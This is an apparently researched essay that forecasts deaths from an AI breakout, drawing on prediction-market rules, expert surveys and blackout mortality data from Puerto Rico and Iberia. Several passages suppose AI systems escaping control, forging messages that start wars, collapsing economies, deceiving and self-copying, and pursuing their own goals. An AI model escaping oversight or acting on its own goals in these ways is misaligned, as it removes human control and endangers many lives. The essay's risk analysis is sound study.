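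These prices imply a very heavy tail. Even if every disaster killed only the minimum for its row, the expected toll before 2040 would be about 79 million, and 70 million of that would come from the 7% chance of a billion deaths.

The chance that a given disaster with 100 deaths grows to a million is lower than 32%, because several such disasters could happen before 2040 and the market on a million deaths pays out if any of them gets that far. Suppose disasters happen independently and at a steady rate. A 78% chance of at least one disaster with 100 deaths then means an average of about 1.5 of them, because e^(−1.5) is about 22%. A 25% chance of at least one with a million deaths means an average of 0.29. Each disaster that kills 100 people would therefore have about a 19% chance (0.29 / 1.5) of killing a million. The chance for the *first* such disaster could be lower still if AI systems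 become more dangerous over time.

The series does not require a breakout. The AI must be the main cause and must have done something most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poorly judged. A disaster in which it correctly followed the orders of an authorised person doesn't count. Deaths from one source are added together over any length of time, but not with deaths from unrelated disasters.

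### What counts as "rogue"

Manifold also has a narrower question, *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths before 2040?* It stood at 10% in April 2025, when the broader series stood at 25% for the same number of deaths by the same date. The narrower question counts deaths only if the AI's actions were unexpected and its operators could not reasonably have predicted them. It excludes cases in which the operators knew the risks and ignored them, as well as deaths from human decisions, such as war, in which AI was merely a tool. Deaths caused by different AI systems are added together if they occur within 365 days.

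These rules give different verdicts on the same invented disasters:

| Disaster | CX50, deaths only | Manifold, "AI disaster" | Manifold, "rogue AI" | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An escaped system forges messages that start a war; two million die | Probably counts | Probably counts | Probably not | Probably counts |
| Two unrelated systems each kill 600,000 people in one year | No | No | Counts | Counts |
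| An escaped system ruins an economy; 400,000 people die in each of three years | Unclear | Counts | Unclear | No |
| A virus that a laboratory designed with AI leaks and kills 10 million | Unclear | Undecided | Probably not | Probably counts |

The last row is marked "undecided" because the market's creator gave no definite answer when a user asked about almost exactly this case. The creator replied that it would depend on the laboratory's safety record, how easily people could blame a human blunder, and how far the AI's contribution explained the virus's deadliness. Traders were therefore betting on a market whose creator had not decided how to resolve one of the most plausible routes to ten million deaths.

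The exclusion for known risks could matter even more for a breakout. OpenAI has publicly called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot, so it would be hard to argue that a later, deadlier escape by one of its models was unforeseeable. Someone applying the "rogue" rules strictly could therefore disqualify the event the question seems to be about.

Other questions use different criteria. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* counts a disaster that a human ordered if the AI planned it. In Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, a user asked whether a fleet of self-driving cars would count if it was safer than human drivers but gradually killed 1,000 people, and was told that it would. At low thresholds, a yes resolution may therefore provide almost no information about loss of control.

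The Metaculus question *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously, cause ...* is closer to the subject, because its title requires the system to act on its own. It has five thresholds, from 100 to one million deaths before 2050. In December 2024 it was still awaiting a moderator's approval, and nobody could forecast on it.

A forecaster can turn the "rogue" price into a conditional forecast by dividing it by the chance of a breakout. Suppose 10% is right, and every disaster it covers follows an uncontrollable breakout. If the chance of a breakout before 2040 is 50%, the chance that a breakout, if it happened, would kill a million people by that date is 20%. If the chance of a breakout is 20%, the conditional chance is 50%. The conditional chance can't be lower than 10%, because the chance of a breakout can't exceed 100%. But some rogue systems might kill a million people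 and still be stoppable. If half the disasters were of that kind, the conditional chances, including the 10% minimum, would halve.

### How far to trust the prices

Very few people set these prices. The market on ten million deaths had nine traders, and the one on a rogue AI before 2040 had three. By contrast, Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of one user's markets, shows 814 traders in a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, priced at 14%. The death-toll markets use mana, a play currency that traders can't cash out, so experts have little reason to spend time correcting a bad price.

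Some of the prices contradict one another. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* has the same rules as the 10% question but splits the answer by date. Its prices for the periods up to 2040 (3%, 7% and 5%) add up to 15%. Traders also gave 14% to the five years before 2050, 11% to the next 25 years, and 31% to the last quarter of the century, a pattern that is hard to reconcile with any view of AI. The prices in June 2025, on an earlier copy of the Manifold market, were identical to those in February 2026, despite eight months of news about AI.

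The average from such a market can be a worse guide than the individual prices. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI systems ...* covers harm within a three-day period by 2027. Its three traders put a 64% chance on the lowest band, under 100 deaths or $100 million in damage. Yet the site's "expected" value was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, nearly all from a 5% chance of the open-ended top band.

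Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That record can't include disasters of this kind, since none has happened. A four-point error would also matter much more for the 7% price on a billion deaths than for a close election.

Long waits for a market to resolve also distort low prices. A trader who was certain that AI would not kill a billion people before 2040 could have bought "no" shares at 93% in April 2025, for a profit of 7.5% over almost 15 years, or about 0.5% a year. Most traders can earn more elsewhere, so a price of 7% can persist even if nearly everyone thinks the true chance is 1%.

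Traders can't collect a payoff after extinction, which pushes prices the other way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, made this point in a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans ...*. He wrote that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone, and the market could then never pay out. Rob Bensinger, commenting on another Manifold question, thought very few people expected the site to survive a disaster with a billion deaths.

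Let p be the chance of the event and e the chance that it happens in a way that leaves nobody to collect. A trader who cares only about winnings that somebody can spend will pay no more for a "yes" share than

(p − e) / (1 − e)

If the true chance of a million deaths is 25%, and 15 percentage points of that come from extinction, the share is worth only 10 / 85, or 12%. A share on 100 deaths with a true chance of 78% is worth 74%, only slightly less. A share on extinction itself is worth nothing, whatever the probability. Since the extinction market traded at 14%, many of its users were evidently not reasoning like this and may have been treating it as an opinion poll. Nobody knows how many of the nine traders in the market on ten million deaths were doing the same, so there is no reliable way to correct its price.

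## Two expert surveys from 2026

Only nine people traded in Manifold's market on ten million deaths. Two surveys published in 2026 had far more respondents, including many people who study AI for a living, and all of them answered before the Hugging Face break-in. Neither survey included a question about an uncontrollable breakout or about a million deaths alone, but a forecaster can get a rough figure from the answers.

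### The MIT study of 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries how much harm AI would do by 2030. The core team works at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the experts see how the group answered and what reasons people gave, without names. They can then revise their answers, but they don't have to agree. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading other people's reasons can expose misunderstandings about a question. This study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

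The 24 risks range from toxic content to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Fifteen points on the top level meant a 15% chance of catastrophe. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments add no new protections against AI, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts.

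The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm. The table shows three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
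| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that nobody can undo |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophe above 10%. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The next table gives the five risks that the experts rated most severe overall, along with "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", the risk most similar to a breakout.

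| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations cut this risk by eight percentage points, to 9%, which implies 17% without them. The other two risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

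### Why these are not forecasts of a million deaths

Environmental harm and unemployment rank so high because a catastrophe in this study need not kill anyone. A loss of $100 billion is enough, and so is a worldwide loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech told the experts to rate a risk that could cause several types of harm by the highest level any of them reached. Ten of the 12 loss-of-control scenarios that Apollo Research costed would count as catastrophic on financial losses alone, including the blackouts and the skirmishes in Asia.

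Ordinary crime might pass the financial threshold too. In the other 2026 survey, the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026, even with slow AI progress, and more in later years. Five years at that rate would come to $125 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. But their question, "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur", did not specify whether to add up losses over the five years. An expert who did so, and who blamed AI for most cybercrime, could have predicted a catastrophe without expecting any deaths.

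News reports have blurred this distinction. The Axios article *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) began by reporting a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that "could kill millions". It gave the full definition, which can also be met by financial or intangible harm, several paragraphs later.

On average, experts gave AI's own goals a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. Every disaster with more than a million deaths counts as catastrophic, so their average estimate for a disaster of that size from that cause can't be higher than 17%, though it could be close to zero. This upper limit is a little uncertain, because some experts may have counted a breakout under "dangerous capabilities", which covers deception and self-copying whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own aims.

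An AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, which is one reason not to add the risks together. In MIT Sloan's release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the figures. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, says in the release that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat a 10% risk of catastrophe as intolerable. That comparison would be stronger if the 10% referred to deaths.

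"AI pursuing its own goals" also covers much more than a breakout, and the 17% averages over experts who were imagining very different things. One applied the phrase to a coding agent that deletes a company's database, and to a laboratory system that creates a virus which leaks and kills humanity. Another expected many narrow systems with small misalignments, each doing limited damage, instead of one superintelligence that is either safe or disastrous. A few doubted that AI has goals at all.

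As with CX50, a few extreme answers can pull up an average. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and that misalignment was among the risks with the greatest disagreement. They also warn that small changes to the scale could have moved some risks across the 10% line.

The panel may have been unusually worried, because some members had nominated themselves and all rated only the dangers they specialised in. Of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel members were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy.

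### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same group new questions about AI every month. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included questions about both small and very large disasters.

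At the lower end of severity, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. The causes they named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

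At the upper end was a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for this probability in two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

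| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts resemble older ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2050 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.73%. The tournament's forecasts did not distinguish between slow and rapid AI progress.

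Medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. In LEAP's earlier waves, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from uncertainty within each expert's own answers, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

The two surveys are hard to reconcile. LEAP's 62% chance of the smaller disaster by 2050, with a quarter of that falling before 2031, implies about a 16% chance by 2031. This is lower than the 21.5% that the MIT panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone, even though LEAP's question covers AI disasters of every kind and has a threshold of 50 deaths instead of a million, with the same $100 billion financial threshold. The MIT study's inclusion of intangible harms, its use of averages instead of medians, and its reliance on specialists rating their own subjects probably explain part of the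 gap. The comparison is a reason to treat the 17% for AI's own goals as a loose upper bound, not an estimate.

Vasco Grilo raised a different doubt in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a summary of the MIT study by one of its authors. Grilo suggested that experts may associate AI with every risk because it is becoming part of everything, not because it has increased the danger. LEAP's answers offer some evidence against this. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance to a catastrophe of any origin by 2100 and a 10% chance to one caused by AI. With slow progress, the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was 2% and AI's share of the total risk was about 30%, which implies a total of roughly 7%. The total seems to double when AI advances quickly, but it would stay the same if experts were only attributing to AI disasters that would have happened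 anyway.

### An estimate for one million deaths

One million deaths lies between LEAP's two death tolls, so a forecaster can estimate its probability by drawing a curve through the two known points. The upper point is about 820 million deaths, a tenth of the world's population of about 8.2 billion. Because the tolls differ so much in size, it makes sense to use logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies a number by ten. The simplest curve is a straight line with both deaths and probability on logarithmic scales, which assumes that every tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by the same factor.

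The first step is to find how far along the line one million lies:

f = (log 1,000,000 − log 50) / (log 820,000,000 − log 50) = (6 − 1.70) / (8.91 − 1.70) ≈ 0.596

One million is therefore about 60% of the way from 50 to 820 million. The probability at that point is a weighted geometric average of the probabilities at the two ends:

P(D ≥ 1,000,000) = P(D ≥ 50)^(1 − f) × P(D ≥ 820,000,000)^f

- With slow progress: 0.62^0.404 × 0.01^0.596 ≈ 0.053, or about 5%
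- With rapid progress: 0.62^0.404 × 0.05^0.596 ≈ 0.138, or about 14%

These are the probabilities that AI will cause a disaster that kills at least a million people by 2050. Each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by about 1.8 if progress is slow and 1.4 if it is rapid. The toll grows much faster than the probability shrinks, so the curve has a heavy tail.

The result is only a rough guide. The 62% includes events that cost $100 billion and kill nobody, so the chance of 50 deaths must be lower. The Forecasting Research Institute published a single figure for the smaller event rather than one for each scenario, although such an event is presumably more likely with rapid progress. The next table shows how much these two problems and two others affect the result. The inputs in every row except the first are invented.

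| Assumption | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% | 14% |
| Only half of the 62% is for events with 50 deaths | 4% | 10% |
| The smaller event has a 50% chance with slow progress and 80% with rapid | 5% | 15% |
| Experts' figures for 820 million deaths are 100 times too high | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Each tenfold increase in deaths subtracts the same number of percentage points | 26% | 28% |

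Halving the lower point reduces the estimated chance of a million deaths by only about a quarter. The upper point has more effect, and the shape of the curve matters a great deal. Without any assumption about shape, the survey shows only that the chance is between the two points, which are 1% and 62% with slow progress and 5% and 62% with rapid progress.

Manifold's prices are a small test of the curve's shape, because they cover the death tolls in between. A straight line on two logarithmic scales, from the price for 100 deaths to the price for a billion, gives 20% for a million deaths. Subtracting the same number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in deaths gives 37%. The actual price was 25%, which favours the first method but suggests that its estimates may be slightly low. The markets had few traders, so this is weak evidence.

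The experts' disagreements are also relevant to the curve's shape. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before any catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the curve falls steeply above the death toll at which governments react, and a million deaths may be much more likely than 820 million. If instead an AI system that can kill a million people can usually kill nearly everyone, the curve is almost flat between one million and 820 million deaths, and the chance of a million deaths is only slightly above 1% or 5%.

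Choosing between the slow and rapid estimates requires a probability for each scenario. The answers to a question in an early LEAP wave can't serve as weights because they are not simple probabilities. The question asked panellists to predict one another's later verdicts on AI progress. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its account after readers pointed this out.

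The same method gives a much lower estimate for 2030. Combining the 16% chance of a smaller event by 2031 with the experts' 2030 figures for the larger catastrophe gives about 0.7% for a million deaths if progress is slow and 3% if it is rapid. Both are far below the MIT study's ceiling of 17%.

None of these results is conditional on a breakout. They also cover disasters caused by terrorists who use AI to make a weapon, armies that use it as intended, and faulty systems that people can easily switch off. As with Manifold's "rogue" price, a forecaster can convert them into probabilities given a breakout by multiplying by the share of million-death disasters that follow a breakout and dividing by the chance of a breakout. If both are 50%, the estimates stay at 5% and 14%.

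Rapid progress would probably also make breakouts more likely, which can reverse the order of the two results. Suppose the share stays at 50%, but the chance of a breakout by 2050 is 10% with slow progress and 50% with rapid progress. If a breakout happens, the chance that it kills a million people is then 26% with slow progress and 14% with rapid progress. Rapid progress can therefore be more dangerous overall even though each breakout is less likely to kill a million people.

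### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on numbers like these. They discuss forecasts of human extinction, but much of their argument also applies to smaller catastrophes. They write that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a probability is not a justification unless the forecaster can explain where it came from.

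Narayanan and Kapoor see only two solid foundations for a probability. One is a reference class, a set of similar past events, which insurers have for car accidents. The other is a model that people have good reason to trust. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Extinction from AI has neither foundation, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

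Those judgements differ. In the 2022 tournament, after the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

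Narayanan and Kapoor show that track records, which normally help in choosing between forecasters, can't do so for very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet the two differ on only about one question in a hundred, and the effect on their scores is so small that it's hard to tell from luck. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way to grade probabilities, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

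They also expect forecasts to be biased upwards. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear it are more likely to join forecasting groups that worry about it. Scoring rules can add to the bias. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, while a forecast of 1% gets only a tiny penalty if it doesn't. Averaging many forecasts won't remove a bias that the forecasters share.

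This argument seriously weakens the interpolation, which depends heavily on the figure for 820 million deaths. If experts overstate that figure a hundredfold, then with slow progress the estimate for a million deaths falls from 5% to 0.3%, as the table shows. Nobody can use track records to rule out an error of that size.

The objection is weaker against a conditional forecast of a million deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor say the central uncertainties are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it. A forecast that begins with an uncontrollable breakout takes the loss of control as given. It still has to estimate what happens next, and there a million deaths has an advantage over extinction, because disasters of that size have happened. Samotsvety, for example, counted four pandemics in the past 100 years that killed more than a million people each,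 and calculated a starting estimate for the next ten years:

1 − (1 − 4/100)^10 = 33.5%

The forecasters then adjusted this for better medicine and the lessons of COVID-19. Past disasters can similarly show how many people die when a virus spreads, a power grid fails or an economy collapses, but not how likely an escaped AI system is to cause any of those things. The objection still fully applies to those probabilities, which remain judgements.

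The problem with track records also shrinks at higher probabilities. The number of forecasts needed in the thought experiment grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the lowest probability the weaker forecaster ever gives. Raising ε from 1% to 10%, which is close to the rapid-progress estimate for a million deaths, cuts the number from about 100 million to about 10,000. No forecaster has made that many forecasts about disasters, but the reduction means exaggeration is easier to detect at 10% than at one in a million.

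Another reply, from a reader of the essay, was that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI development would be unnecessary or would probably make things worse. They argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule for a ban on open models or a halt to AI research. It is less relevant to a hospital buying backup generators or a health ministry stockpiling masks, since these measures restrict nobody and would be useful in disasters unrelated to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible.

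People can check forecasts of nearer and better-defined events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closer to this kind of forecast than either 2026 survey does. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models passed particular tests or if governments and companies adopted particular safeguards. The specialists expected a substantial increase in risk if models passed the tests. One year without an epidemic would be weak evidence of whether they were right, but anyone can check whether the models have passed.

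## Infrastructure failure: Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often expected a smaller AI disaster to come from faults in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. No AI system has yet caused a country-scale blackout lasting months, but Hurricane Maria caused one in Puerto Rico, a US island territory of 3.3 million people, and researchers have estimated the deaths in several ways. Maria hit on 20 September 2017, two weeks after Hurricane Irma, and power, water, telephones and medical care failed together. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018), a survey led from Harvard, found that the average household had no electricity for 84 of the next 102 days, no water for 68 and no mobile phone coverage for 41. In the remotest areas, 83% of households had no electricity for the whole period.

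### Why the first count was 64

By December 2017 the official death toll was 64. In August 2018 the governor, Ricardo Rosselló, raised it to 2,975 (Axios, *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study*, 2018). The new figure came from a study he had commissioned, George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*.

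The university's researchers found that the official count covered only direct deaths, such as drownings and deaths from flying debris or collapsing buildings. A forensic institute also had to confirm each death, which meant taking the body to San Juan or sending an examiner to it. Most doctors had no training in filling out death certificates, especially after a disaster. Some told the researchers that they hesitated to attribute deaths to the hurricane because the judgement seemed subjective or might expose them to legal liability. Staff at the death registry saw daily deaths rise far above the usual 75 or so, yet hardly any certificates mentioned the storm. Puerto Rico has since required every licensed doctor to take training in certifying hurricane deaths, according to *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*.

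The revised toll is 46 times the first one. A government that counted only the deaths it could trace directly to an escaped AI system might undercount by a similar factor.

### Two estimates of the excess

Both main studies estimated excess deaths, but they used different data. Researchers at George Washington University used every registered death. They modelled how many people of each age and sex normally die each month in richer and poorer municipalities, based on the records for July 2010 to August 2017. The model gave 13,633 expected deaths without the hurricane from September 2017 to February 2018, and the registry recorded 16,608. The difference gives an estimate of 2,975 excess deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,658 to 3,290.

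This result depends on a correction for people who left. Puerto Rico's population fell by about 8% in those months, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths, so the correction lowers the expected number and raises the excess. A critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the toll at about 1,100 and objected that the university had also modelled a scenario without the departures but had publicised only the higher figure. But without the correction, the expected number of deaths in Puerto Rico includes deaths among people who had moved to Florida. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) made no such correction and still found 1,650 more deaths from mid-September to March than in the same months a year earlier.

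Kishore and colleagues did not use death certificates to count deaths after the storm. They interviewed 3,299 randomly chosen households, with 9,522 members, and asked who had died. The households reported 18 deaths in 2017 before the hurricane and 38 between the hurricane and the end of the year. The annual death rate after the storm was therefore

38 / (9,504 × 102 / 365) = 0.0143

or 14.3 per thousand people. This was 62% above the official rate for the same period of 2016 and implied 4,645 excess deaths by 31 December.

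The interval around that figure is very wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the estimate rests on so few deaths. The sample included 38 deaths, only about 15 more than the researchers would have expected in a normal year, and each stood for roughly 320 across the island. The survey also missed people who had lived alone before they died, since nobody was left to answer. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740.

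The study with the lower figure covers a longer period, so the difference in periods doesn't explain the gap. George Washington University estimated 2,098 deaths for September to December alone, with an interval of 1,872 to 2,315. That whole range lies inside the survey's interval, so the studies don't contradict each other. The lower estimate is better because it draws on thousands of recorded deaths instead of 38.

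### How an outage kills

Households in the survey blamed about a third of the deaths after the storm on delayed or prevented medical care, and fewer than one in ten directly on the hurricane. Cowan and colleagues compared death certificates and showed which illnesses became deadlier.

| Cause of death | Mid-September to March, a year earlier | After Maria | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 2,656 | 3,023 | +14% |
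| Diabetes | 1,766 | 1,966 | +11% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1,205 | 1,437 | +19% |
| Chronic respiratory disease | 864 | 985 | +14% |
| End-stage kidney disease | 490 | 556 | +13% |
| Sepsis | 409 | 566 | +38% |
| Cancer | 2,883 | 2,757 | −4% |

Most of these people were already ill and depended on something that needed power. In the survey, 14% of households had trouble getting medicine and nearly 10% had trouble using breathing equipment that runs on electricity. Others found clinics closed or doctors absent. Kidney patients need regular dialysis, which requires electricity and clean water. In the most remote areas, 9% of households could not reach emergency services by phone. Dirty water may have contributed to the rise in sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but the death certificates don't show whether it did.

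Some deaths during a power outage come from people's attempts to cope without electricity. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) describes carbon monoxide poisoning from generators and heaters used in closed rooms, and fires started by candles. Junctions without working lights cause road accidents. Heatwaves and cold spells make any outage deadlier, because people lose their air conditioning or heating when they most need it.

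The deaths in Puerto Rico also continued long after the storm. At the end of February, the risk of death in the poorest municipalities was still about one and a half times the expected level.

### Scaling Maria to a million deaths

George Washington University's estimate means that 0.09% of the population died. At that rate, a million deaths would require an equally bad outage for about 1.1 billion people, or one person in seven on Earth. The other estimates lead to very different figures.

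| Basis | Deaths | Share of population | People needed for a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official count | 64 | 0.002% | 52 billion |
| All registered deaths | 2,975 (2,658–3,290) | 0.09% | 1.1 billion (1.0–1.3 billion) |
| Household survey | 4,645 (793–8,498) | 0.14% | 720 million (390 million–4.2 billion) |
| Survey, corrected for people living alone | 5,740 (1,506–9,889) | 0.17% | 580 million (340 million–2.2 billion) |

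Someone who applied the death rate from the first official count to the world's 8.2 billion or so people would have estimated fewer than a million deaths, and concluded that no blackout could kill a million people.

These figures assume an outage as long as Puerto Rico's. To vary the length, a forecaster can divide the 2,098 deaths up to December by the number of people and the average days without power:

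2,098 / (3,327,917 × 84) ≈ 7.5 deaths per million people per day

This rate counts every excess death as a result of the outage, although the hurricane also wrecked homes and roads. It is also no higher for the tenth week without power than for the first.

| Outage | People | Length | Deaths at Maria's daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal | 55 million | 10 hours | 170 |
| United States | 340 million | 2 weeks | 36,000 |
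| EU and United States | 790 million | 3 months | 530,000 |
| United States | 340 million | 1 year | 930,000 |
| Whole world | 8.2 billion | 16 days | 1 million |
| Whole world | 8.2 billion | 3 months | 5.5 million |

The third row matches Apollo Research's blackout scenario. The rows for the whole world include hundreds of millions of people who already live without electricity.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

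The first row describes a real event, the complete failure of the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years. The rest of the European grid kept running. Engineers had restored about 99% of Spanish demand by seven the next morning. Some areas waited up to 16 hours for power, which heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* describes as a very fast recovery for an outage of that size.

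Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. In Portugal they found six, with an interval from 65 fewer deaths than expected to 73 more. The total of 173 is almost exactly what Maria's daily rate predicts.

Much of that agreement must be luck. Over the full week, the Spanish estimate falls to 72 and its interval includes zero, perhaps because the blackout hastened the deaths of very frail people by only a few days. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, used Spain's monitoring system and found 147 excess deaths over the same three days. They made the same calculation for 162 spring days in six different years, and 11 of the other days had a larger excess. The weather in Spain was also mild,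 whereas the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States happened in August. After that blackout, accidental deaths rose by about 122% and other deaths by 25%, compared with a 2.4% rise in deaths in Spain. The evidence still strongly suggests that an outage of a few hours kills hundreds of people at most, even when it affects more than 50 million.

### What the scaling leaves out

Puerto Rico belongs to a rich country whose other power grids were still working, so food, fuel and repair crews could come from the mainland, and residents could go there. None of the studies lists starvation among the main causes of death. If the outage had covered the mainland too, far less help would have been available, and residents would have had nowhere nearby to go.

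However, Puerto Rico's population is fairly old, and 42% of its people have high blood pressure. The same outage might kill fewer people in a younger country, or in one where a hurricane had not just destroyed roofs and roads.

The food supply is the largest unknown. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, modelled how a long outage would affect food in the US. Their model links the power grid to liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce, and they checked it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. A cyberattack on the grid would badly disrupt food supplies, but fair distribution might prevent famine. If the grid took a year to recover, widespread famine could follow.

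Backup generators would not fully replace a failed power grid. According to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), standby generators in the United States could produce 56% of the country's electricity if they all ran at full capacity all year. But fuel could run short, and even a new generator would wear out after 1.1 to 3.4 years of continuous use.

Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) are more hopeful. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, they calculated that farming without industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over after a worldwide electrical failure. Their calculation covers how much food people could grow, but famine also depends on whether the food reaches people in time. People in cities would need food before the next harvest.

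### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

A much higher estimate has circulated in Washington since 2008 for deaths from an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that could damage electronics over a wide area and leave the United States without power for a year. Pry (2014), testifying to a House committee in support of a bill to protect the grid, warned that such an event could kill "9 of 10 Americans". Power Magazine reported that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress that one estimate put deaths within about a year at two thirds of the population and another put them at 90%.

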